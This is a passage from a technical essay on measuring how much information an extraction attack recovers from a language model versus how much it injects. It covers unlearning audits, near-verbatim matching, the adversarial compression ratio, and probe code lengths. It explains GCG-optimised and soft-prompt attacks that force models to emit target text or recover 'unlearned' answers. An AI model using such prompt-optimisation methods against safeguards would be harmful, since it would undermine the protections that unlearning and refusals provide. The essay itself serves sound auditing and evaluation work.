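| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 8 | 80 |
| 55% | 0.29 | 29 | 110 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 64 | 140 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 137 | 180 |
| 100% | 2 | 200 | 200 |

(The estimate of 380 bits for 55% on WMDP-Bio came from this formula.)

Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces use the same expression to rate how fast a user can select symbols. *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (2023) gives it for any number of options. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) derives it by assuming that all symbols are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. The second assumption matters less here. According to *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (2025), no code for equally likely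 symbols can reach a given accuracy with fewer bits than this expression gives, however the errors are distributed, though reaching that minimum requires coding many answers together.

The formula also bounds the probability that a blind guesser does well on a finite test. If $a$ is above 25%, the chance of guessing at least a fraction $a$ of $n$ questions correctly is at most $2^{-nb}$, where $b$ is the number of bits per question. For 70 out of 100, the bound is $2^{-64}$, so the 64 bits can be used directly in the counting bound.

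Below 25% accuracy, the expression rises again. If a model gets all 100 questions wrong, its answers rule out one option on each, which gives 41.5 bits. An unlearned model that scores far below chance has probably learned to avoid the right answers, which requires that it still hold information about them.

If the right answers are not evenly distributed, the formula overstates the information recovered. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial, works through the two-option case. If 80% of the answers are "no", always answering "no" scores 80% and takes zero bits. Reaching 90% takes $h(0.2)-h(0.1) = 0.25$ bits per question, compared with 0.53 on a balanced test.

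A blind guesser is also a weak reference for a capable model, which can often eliminate options by common sense. Suppose a reference model without the knowledge under test scores 40% on the 100 questions. If it is equally unsure about every question, raising its score to 70% takes about 56 bits, the difference between two rows of the table. If it is instead certain of 20 answers and guesses blindly on the other 80, it also scores 40%, but the message only has to help with those 80, and getting 50 of them right takes only 36 bits. Because the count depends on more than the reference's accuracy, the auditor should record the probability the reference assigns to every option.

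### Near-verbatim matches

Many tests accept an output that differs slightly from the target. This is reasonable, since a model that changes one comma in a page has still reproduced the page, but it makes success easier and lowers the count. If $B(y)$ is the set of texts that would have counted as a match for the output $y$, the recovered information is

$$-\log_2 \sum_{v \in B(y)} q(v).$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that more than $10^{12}$ strings differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. If all strings were equally likely, accepting any of these as a match would reduce the information recovered by about 40 bits.

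Accepting near matches usually reduces the measured information much less for ordinary text, because nearly all of the accepted strings are nonsense and have almost no probability under a good reference. Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in 50-token Wikipedia passages. The share they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for passages newer than the model stayed near zero.

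Allowing small differences also reveals memorisation that exact matching misses. Llama 2 70B, sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, could not generate 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but those passages were extractable with up to five edits. Many of the edits only changed the spacing around punctuation.

An auditor who applies the Morris formula should therefore allow the same tolerance for both models. For one *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B produces the exact text with probability 0.143 and an acceptable variant with probability at least 0.716. Accepting variants lowers the surprisal under that model from 2.8 bits to at most 0.5. Counting that reduction while requiring an exact match from the reference model would inflate the difference between the two models.

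A trillion probabilities are too many to add up, so Cooper and colleagues search for the most probable variants and sum those. The resulting lower bound on the total is cautious for the attacked model, but using one for the reference overstates the recovered information. A crude but safe alternative is to take the surprisal of the most probable acceptable text and subtract the logarithm of the number of acceptable texts. If that surprisal is 150 bits, allowing two substitutions leaves at least 110 bits.

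### Many possible targets

An attack that may succeed on any of $N$ targets has $N$ chances, so the count of recovered information falls by $\log_2 N$ bits. $N$ is easy to underestimate in ordinary text. A book of 100,000 tokens has nearly 100,000 places where a match could start, which lowers the count by 16.6 bits. If a match is accepted anywhere in 15 trillion tokens of training data, the reduction is 43.8 bits.

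A 50-token passage with a surprisal of 150 bits still has 106 bits left after this correction. A five-word match at 4 bits a word starts with only 20 bits, and accounting for the free choice of position within a single book leaves 3.4. If the attacker also makes 100 attempts of 300 words each, the match can start at any of about 30,000 places in the output, which subtracts another 15 bits. Some five-word matches are then likely even if the model has never seen the book.

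An auditor must use the surprisal of the extracted passage rather than the book's average, which would be too high because attacks succeed most easily on predictable passages. Cooper and colleagues scored every 50-token window of several books published too recently for Llama 3.1 70B to have seen them. After they removed quotations from older works, the most predictable window in each book had a probability between about $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, or 70 to 90 bits of surprisal. Assuming 3 bits per token would give such a window 150 bits.

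If an attack succeeds on several targets, the auditor can count them together. Suppose it recovers 10 of 1,000 planted 12-digit canaries. The 10 canaries contain 398.6 bits in total. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 canaries from 1,000, so the auditor subtracts 77.8 bits for the free choice, leaving 320.8. This deduction is 7.8 bits per success, compared with 10 for a single success among 1,000. The auditor still has to subtract whatever the attack injected from the 320.8 bits.

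The correction is harder to offset when the evidence comes from comparing a passage with a sample of unseen ones. If a passage scores higher than all of 5,000 comparable unseen passages, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 5,001, which provides 12.3 bits of evidence. Searching through 5,000 candidates for one that passes cancels all 12.3 bits. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of any false claim among 5,000 candidates to 0.1% would require about five million unseen passages.

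## Counting the information in an optimised prompt

The search for an optimised prompt uses the whole target, so only the channel limit, not the source limit, can show that the model contributed. A short prompt of ordinary tokens can have a channel limit low enough to show this, but the limit for even a single trained vector is usually far too high.

### The price of a hard prompt

A prompt of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can carry at most $L \log_2 V$ bits. That is 15.0 bits per token for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 17.0 for Llama 3, which has 128,256. Including all shorter prompts barely raises the limit, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by $V$.

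For a prompt in ordinary English, this limit is much higher than necessary, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish nobody would type. The auditor can instead measure each prompt's information by its surprisal under a language model, which is roughly its length in bits after arithmetic coding with that model. At 4 bits per token, a 20-token request contains 80 bits instead of 299.

The counting bound still holds with these prices. Let $c(m)$ be the price of prompt $m$. If the prices are surprisals under some probability distribution over prompts, then $\sum_m 2^{-c(m)} \le 1$. A target drawn from the reference distribution matches the output of prompt $m$, with a surprisal of at least $c(m)+k$, with probability at most $2^{-(c(m)+k)}$. Adding this up over all prompts gives

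$$\sum_m 2^{-(c(m)+k)} \le 2^{-k}.$$

The attacker may choose the prompt after seeing the target, but the auditor has to decide beforehand how many bits each possible prompt counts for. Optimised prompts are often gibberish, to which a language model may assign more than 15 bits per token. An auditor who doesn't know what the search will find can use whichever of the two counting methods gives fewer bits and add one bit to record which it was.

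The auditor should measure the information in the prompt and the output with equally good reference models. Suppose a prompt consists of a 50-token passage and an instruction to repeat it. A capable reference model encodes the passage in 150 bits and the instruction in 20. The prompt then contains 170 bits and the output 150, so the surplus is −20, as it should be for a copy. If the auditor measured the output with a small model that needs 250 bits to encode it, the same copy would show a surplus of 80 bits.

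A common extraction test uses the opening of a passage as the prompt and checks whether the model continues it correctly. A 50-token opening could carry 748 bits at the full rate, far more than most continuations contain. But the opening belongs to the document, so the auditor can give it to the reference model as well. Surprisals add up along a text:

$$-\log_2 q(\text{opening, continuation}) = -\log_2 q(\text{opening}) - \log_2 q(\text{continuation} \mid \text{opening}).$$

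If the auditor counts the whole text as recovered and the opening as injected, the surplus is the number of bits needed to encode the continuation given the opening. Leaving the opening out of both counts and giving it to the reference as context produces the same result. If the continuation takes 120 bits given the opening, the surplus is 120 bits either way.

The auditor has to choose the opening without looking at how well it works. Cooper and colleagues note that some tests try a range of openings, from empty to the longest available, and may keep the one with the best score. With lengths from 0 to 50 tokens, choosing by score adds $\log_2 51 = 5.7$ bits to the information the attack injects.

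### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that needs no reference model. They define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) as

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the target and $|x^*|$ is the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. A string from the training data counts as memorised if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1 in their experiments.

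Trying every prompt is infeasible, so the search for short ones uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm from earlier research on making models break their safety rules. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each token of the prompt, tries a batch of single replacements, and keeps the one that makes the target most probable. The search starts with five random tokens. Whenever it succeeds, it starts again with one token fewer, and whenever it fails, with five more. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

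On Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data, 47% of 100 famous quotations passed, with an average ratio of 1.17. After ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, 11% passed and the average ratio fell to 0.68. None of the controls passed on the Pythia models. These were 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and sentences from Associated Press articles newer than the models.

The method also exposed superficial unlearning. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them.

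The random strings were almost certain to give this result. Each random token contains as much information as a prompt token can carry, and Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there is only about one shorter prompt for every 50,000 possible targets. The chance that any of the 100 strings had a shorter prompt was at most about 0.2%, whatever the model had memorised. This control therefore provides no evidence about text that a model can partly predict. The news sentences were the more informative control, but they were used only on Pythia models.

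### Gretzky and Brunson in bits

Both prompts that Cooper and colleagues found for Llama 2 13B, a stronger model, pass this test. The ratio is 1.21 for Wayne Gretzky's line and 1.05 for Jalen Brunson's sentence, which cannot have been in the model's training data.

The ratio treats a token of the target as worth the same as a token of the prompt. But an optimised token can carry 15 bits, while a token of predictable text contains perhaps 3 to 5. The prompts also left something to chance, because Cooper and colleagues accepted an average probability of 0.9 per token, and that remainder belongs on the attack's side too:

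| | Gretzky | Brunson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in prompt | 14 | 22 |
| Tokens in target | 17 | 23 |
| Most the prompt could carry (bits) | 209.5 | 329.2 |
| Left to chance (bits, at most) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Recovered at 3 bits per token | 51 | 69 |
| Surplus at 3 bits per token | −161 | −264 |
| Surplus at 5 bits per token | −127 | −218 |

Neither result is close to a surplus. A surplus would require the target's tokens to average 12.5 bits each for Gretzky and 14.5 for Brunson, nearly as much as random tokens contain.

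If the reference needs $s$ bits per token, a surplus requires

$$\text{ACR} > \frac{\log_2 V}{s}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold should therefore be about 5 for text at 3 bits per token and about 3 for text at 5 bits per token, instead of 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a similar approach, which sets the threshold by arithmetic coding under a model that has certainly not seen the target. They also tried a threshold based on SMAZ, a compression program for short texts, and many fewer strings passed. They preferred to count tokens with a threshold of 1 because people without technical training, such as judges, would find it more intuitive.

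Cooper and colleagues instead suggest adding a penalty for each target word that the prompt reuses. This could make the Brunson sentence fail, since the prompt reuses several of its words, but would not affect Gretzky's line, whose prompt contains none of its words. A count in bits does not need the penalty because every token already counts for the full 15 bits.

The stricter threshold also rejects text that the model has almost certainly memorised. The first example in Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper is a 4-token prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!", that produces the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question." The prompt could carry about 60 bits, and the line contains only 36 to 60 bits at 3 to 5 per token, so there is no surplus even for one of the most quoted lines in English. An auditor would do better to type the first half of the line and give the same half to the reference,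 because then the prompt adds no information that the reference lacks and all the information in the second half counts as extracted.

Some optimised prompts pass the stricter test. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat for a famous quote and appended two optimised tokens, "Iron imper". The model responded with a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The request is generic, so only the two tokens count as injected information, and they can carry 30 bits. At 4 bits per word, the quotation contains 64 bits, 34 more than the tokens can carry.

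Anyone who reuses the published code should check the text the model generates. The code tests whether each target token is the most probable one given the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). When every token matches, this is in theory equivalent to greedy decoding, but tiny numerical differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of their 16 runs, the code reported success for a prompt that did not reproduce the target when the model generated text.

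### Soft prompts can supply the answer

One soft vector can carry 65,536 bits, as many as 4,379 hard tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects an audit.

They used TOFU with Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each, they compared the original model, which had never seen TOFU's invented authors, with a version fine-tuned on TOFU and with versions that had then undergone one of seven unlearning methods. They appended vectors to each question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the right answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

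| Version | Llama 2 (vectors needed) | Llama 3 (vectors needed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never saw TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No two versions of a model differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.509. This is weak evidence that they were equally easy to attack, because the standard deviations were above 3 and the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The first row is much stronger evidence, because the original models contained no information about the authors, so the attack must have supplied everything in the answers that could not be predicted from the questions and ordinary English.

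A rough calculation suggests why the versions looked alike. A 40-token answer at 3 bits per token contains 120 bits, but if a model remembers the answer well, the attack may have to supply only 10 of them. One vector can easily hold either amount, so counting vectors cannot distinguish the two cases. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The average of three vectors therefore probably reflects how hard it was to optimise within 3,000 steps, and has little to do with how much information was missing.

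They also trained soft prompts to produce random strings of printable characters. There are 94 such characters, so each contains $\log_2 94 = 6.55$ bits. One vector was enough for 150 characters, or 983 bits, and ten vectors produced more than 400 characters, or 2,622 bits. The paper's introduction calls these tokens, but the experiment used characters. They stopped there because of limited computing power, so these figures are not the most the vectors can hold.

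They tried only five strings of each length, but all five succeeded, which is enough to show a large capacity. If at least half of all 150-character strings are reachable with one vector, the vector must be able to select among $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 94^{150}$ outputs, which takes 982 bits. Even if only one string in a thousand were reachable, the capacity would be 973 bits.

The vectors themselves do not show where the answer came from. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart vectors optimised on the original model and vectors optimised on the fine-tuned one. It learned its training examples but could not decisively classify vectors from the unlearned models.

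### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the most text that a single vector can make a model reproduce. They froze the model, placed one trainable vector in front of the text, and optimised the vector for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing.

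They used three kinds of text. The first consisted of old books from Project Gutenberg, which many models have probably seen in training. The second was fan fiction published after October 2024, later than the models' training data. For the third, they drew words at random from a list of 100,000. They also measured the information gain, which is how far the vector reduces the text's surprisal under the model. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

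| Text | Longest success (tokens) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model reproduced twice as many tokens of ordinary text as of random words because each vector could remove about the same amount of surprisal from either, and ordinary text has less surprisal per token. Possible exposure to the old books made no visible difference. This shows that success with a soft prompt is no sign that the model had memorised the books, though it may have memorised some of them.

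Kuratov and colleagues define the gain in bits, but the usual software for training language models computes surprisal in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so if they forgot to convert, the true gain would be 7,020 bits instead of 4,866.

The gain is probably in bits, judging by a rough check against other figures in their paper. They say that the 1,568-token text takes about 0.8 times as much storage as the vector, which makes about 6,550 characters of 8 bits each. The vector removed nearly all of the text's surprisal, so without it the surprisal under Llama 3.1 8B must have been about 0.74 units per character. They also compressed the old books by arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M, a model one-fiftieth the size, and needed 1.18 bits per character. If the unit is bits, the larger model needs 37% less, which is plausible. If it is nats, the larger model needs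 1.07 bits per character, only 9% less, which would be surprisingly poor. In either unit, the gain is far more information than a typical secret or quotation contains.

A gain of 4,866 bits is 7% of the nominal 65,536, or about one bit of text for every 13 bits of vector. Fort (2023) reported a similar inefficiency in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, where attacks that change a model's internal activations needed between 16 and 25 bits of control over the input for each bit of output.

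The 99% criterion was too lenient. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1,568-token experiment and got 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing but an average of 40% under greedy decoding. In another set of runs, accuracy fell from 99% to less than 1%. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the rest of the text was wrong too.

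They then extended the text one token at a time, adding each token only once the model reproduced all the previous ones. This way, a single vector made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens exactly under greedy decoding, with a gain of 4,391 bits. Some of the original reproductions were not real, but this result confirms the very large capacity.

A vector that forces a model to produce a long text also disrupts the model in other ways. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell to about zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. This damage might help an auditor detect a vector that contains the text itself, but the auditor would first have to find out whether a vector that only triggers a memory does less damage.

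### Why measured capacity is not a limit

The channel limit should be 65,536 bits rather than the measured 4,866, because measured capacity shows only how much one optimisation method put in, and a better method may put in more. When Tarasov and colleagues changed how the optimiser moved through the space of possible vectors, the average for SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 tokens to 957. An auditor who had used 335 tokens as the limit would have credited the model with information that the attack could have supplied.

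A valid limit has to cover every possible vector. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive one from a model's numerical precision. If each of a vector's $d$ numbers lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model can't distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$, then $m$ vectors can produce at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

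different outputs. The logarithm of this number is the channel limit, and it grows in proportion to $m$. Beyond a certain length, the share of all texts that any soft prompt can produce therefore falls exponentially. Sampling does not help much, because a text that no prompt produces under greedy decoding cannot have a probability above 50% under sampling either.

More careful versions of the argument lower the limit, but in the seven models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the tightest limit was still 4.6 to 10.8 times the capacity they observed.

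For most targets, therefore, no optimised soft prompt will show a surplus. At the nominal limit, and with text at 3 bits per token, one vector would have to produce nearly 22,000 tokens, about a fifth of a novel, before the extracted information exceeded the injected information.

### Selecting among outputs

Using knowledge of the target to keep one of $N$ outputs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and so does choosing one of $N$ prompts from a list.

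Suppose an auditor writes 200 prompts before seeing a random nine-digit canary. A script draws 500 outputs from each prompt, compares all 100,000 with the canary, and finds one match. The canary contains 29.9 bits, and selecting the match from 100,000 outputs could have supplied $\log_2 100{,}000 = 16.6$ of them. The surplus is 13.3 bits, so a model that had never seen the canary would produce a match with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

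The choice of prompt accounts for only 7.6 of the 16.6 bits, however long the prompts are, because the auditor fixed the list in advance. If the auditor had been free to write any 30-token prompt after seeing the canary, that prompt could have carried 449 bits.

Selection adds nothing if it doesn't depend on the target. If the auditor instead submits the most frequent output and only then learns whether it is right, that is a single guess, so the surplus is the full 29.9 bits. The attack on GPT-2 by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues lies in between. They picked their 1,800 candidates without knowing which were training text, so checking them could add at most 10.8 bits to any one match.

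If the checker intervenes while the model is still generating, counting outputs underestimates the information the checker adds. Suppose an auditor assembles a 12-digit canary one digit at a time, drawing each digit from the model until it is right. A model that guesses blindly needs about 120 draws, so counting outputs gives $\log_2 120 = 6.9$ bits. But the auditor's checks supply the entire canary by selecting one digit out of ten twelve times, which adds $12 \times \log_2 10 = 39.9$ bits.

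Teacher forcing works the same way, since it replaces each wrong token with the right one before the model continues. In a text of 1,568 tokens, a 99% threshold allows 15 errors. Specifying their positions and the correct token for each, out of 128,256, takes about 370 bits. That is a small part of the 4,866 bits in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, but nine times the information in a 12-digit canary.

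The thousands of choices that GCG makes using the target don't need to be counted separately, because the limit on the prompt's length already covers them.

### Choosing a prompt format and a control

An auditor who can extract the target using its own opening or a list of prompts written in advance has little reason to optimise a prompt. These prompts add few or no bits, so most of the extracted information counts as surplus. But they may fail to extract information that the model holds.

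An optimised hard prompt may reach more of that information, but it needs a strict cap on its length. The following caps leave a surplus of at least 20 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000:

| Target | Recovered (bits) | Longest prompt (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-digit canary | 39.9 | 1 |
| 70% on 100 four-option questions | 64 | 2 |
| 23-token sentence at 3 bits per token | 69 | 3 |
| 50-token passage at 3 bits per token | 150 | 8 |
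| 150 random characters | 983 | 64 |

These caps are much lower than is common. The prompt that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio, for example, had 100 tokens. A search may well find nothing within eight tokens even if the model has memorised the passage. Chen and colleagues think hard prompts might suit audits better than soft ones because hard prompts are weaker. But they point out that attackers often use hard prompts to force only the first few words of a response, and that it is unclear whether such prompts could extract a whole unlearned passage.

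If the auditor needs a longer prompt, or a soft one, the limit will usually exceed the information in the target. The auditor can then test whether the same attack can produce random strings with as many bits as the target. These strings would be much shorter than the target. To match a 50-token passage of 150 bits, for instance, the auditor would use 23 random characters. Kuratov and colleagues' results support matching by bits, since for the Llama models a vector carried about as many bits of random words as of ordinary text. On Pythia-1.4B, a vector carried 40% more bits of random words, so a random-string control would overstate what the attack can do with ordinary text on that model.

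If the attack produces the random strings, it could have supplied the passage too, so its success with the passage is not evidence of memory. If it fails on the random strings but succeeds with the passage, the model probably contributed something, although a better optimiser might have managed both. That contribution could still be ordinary prediction rather than memory, and random strings cannot test for this because they are unpredictable. To rule out prediction, the auditor has to run the same search, with the same cap and number of steps, on comparable text the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues did this with Brunson's sentence and then developed the method into a calibrated test.

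## Counting the information in a trained probe

A model can hold information that no prompt makes it print. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for it with a probe. As the model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from an activation, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. The auditor supplies the correct labels for the training examples, and the model's weights stay fixed.

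The labels used to train a probe are injected information. A probe with enough capacity can learn the answers from these labels and then predict them well, even if the model never encoded those answers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label words with 45 possible part-of-speech tags, using about 40,000 sentences. As a control, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them.

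A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe only computes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe this large could have learned most of the tags word by word.

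*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a check on probes, but accuracy on random tags also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. To memorise that "dog" is tagged as an adverb, a probe must first identify "dog" from its activation, which is easier with some models than others. Selectivity is also a difference between two percentages, so an auditor cannot compare it with a number of injected bits.

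### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate probes by code length instead of accuracy. Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of $K$ equally likely labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 5.5 bits for 45 tags. With a good probe, the labels take fewer bits because they have little surprisal under its predictions. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the code length must account for the probe as well.

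In a two-part code, she sends the probe's parameters $\theta$ and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Sending every parameter at full precision is wasteful. Voita and Titov's standard probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.1 million parameters. Sending them at 16 bits each would take 33 million bits, over six times as many as sending all 950,000 training labels without a probe.

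The variational code reduces this cost by sending each parameter only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the parameters, and training produces a narrower distribution $\beta$. The code length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\ell(\theta)\right].$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the total surprisal of the labels under a probe with parameters $\theta$, and the relative entropy $D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)$ measures the information in the probe. A parameter that can vary freely without making the predictions worse keeps its prior distribution and adds nothing to the relative entropy.

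The prequential code, which Voita and Titov call the online code, avoids sending the probe at all. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, its random starting values and the training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block ends at $t_S=n$:

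$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\ \sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Here $p_{j-1}$ stands for the predictions of the probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ examples. Each label adds to the total its surprisal under a probe that has not yet trained on it, so memorising the label afterwards does not lower the total. A probe that needs many examples has a higher total because its early predictions are poor.

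### A prequential code worked by hand

Suppose we have eight examples: "dog", "eat", "cat", "run", and then the same four words again. Each label is either noun or verb, so sending all eight labels without a probe takes 8 bits.

Suppose the model's activations contain a number that is high for nouns and low for verbs. The probe has to learn how reliably this number predicts the label. It estimates the probability that the number gives the right label as $(m+1)/(s+2)$, where $s$ is the number of examples so far and $m$ is how many times the number gave the right label. For the control, a coin toss assigns each word a label. The probe then has to learn each word's label separately, so it applies the same formula to that word's earlier examples.

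| Example | Real label: probability | Bits | Random label: probability | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| eat | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| cat | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| run | 4/5 | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| dog | 5/6 | 0.26 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| eat | 6/7 | 0.22 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| cat | 7/8 | 0.19 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| run | 8/9 | 0.17 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1/9 | 3.17 | 1/81 | 6.34 |

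After these eight examples, the probe would label all four words correctly in both tasks, so its accuracy on these words would be the same for both. The random labels took twice as many bits because the probe had to learn four separate facts instead of one rule.

The code for the random labels was still 1.66 bits shorter than the full 8 bits, although the model had no information about those labels. The repeated words made the code shorter. A code shorter than $n\log_2 K$ is therefore not enough to show that the model had information about the labels.

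### Code length against accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with these codes. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word a vector that ignores the rest of the sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Each cell gives the result for the real tags and then the random ones:

| Layer | Accuracy | Prequential code (thousand bits) | Variational code (thousand bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
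| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but needed 75% more bits to learn them. Voita and Titov treat the accuracy figures as an error, and report that accuracy gave the same wrong order in eight of ten probe designs, while code length never did. Calling that order wrong is a little harsh, because the random tags really are easier to get right from layer 0. A word alone determines its random tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. But accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn.

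With the variational code, the difference also appears in the probe's size, because training removes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. At layer 1, the probe's hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

They then compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors were random matrices. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one. The prequential code was 192,000 bits long for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one, or 53% longer. The random model's error rate was also nearly double the trained model's, but a two-point gap in accuracy is easy to dismiss.

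The random model also helps isolate the effect of training the layer. The word vectors alone needed 462,000 bits, so the trained layer saved 270,000. The random layer saved 168,000 of those bits just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. Comparing the trained layer only with the word vectors would have wrongly attributed the entire saving to ELMo's training of that layer.

### Can activations contain more than the sentence?

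Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to probing in general. A fixed model computes its activations from the input sentence, so by the data-processing inequality the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite later proofs that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do preserve their whole input in this sense. A perfect probe would therefore measure only a fact about language, not anything about the model.

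On this view, a representation encoding the labels is no different from a probe learning the task, so asking which has happened makes no sense. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however large, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information.

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can fail to extract information that a representation contains. They compared BERT, a 2018 Google model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word and also reflect its context, so in theory they cannot be less informative about parts of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less information from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers need a formal measure of how easily a probe can extract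 information. Code length is such a measure. Two representations can contain the same information about the labels, even if a probe needs 50 examples to learn the rule from one and 50,000 to learn it from the other.

The objection also looks different when the information is a secret. Suppose 1,000 invented people each have a random four-digit code, and an auditor wants to know whether a model has learned the codes. A perfect probe needs only the names as input, because the probe itself can contain the whole list of codes. Mutual information doesn't count the 13,288 bits in that list, but in an extraction test the auditor has to count them as information the attack injected.

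### Usable information

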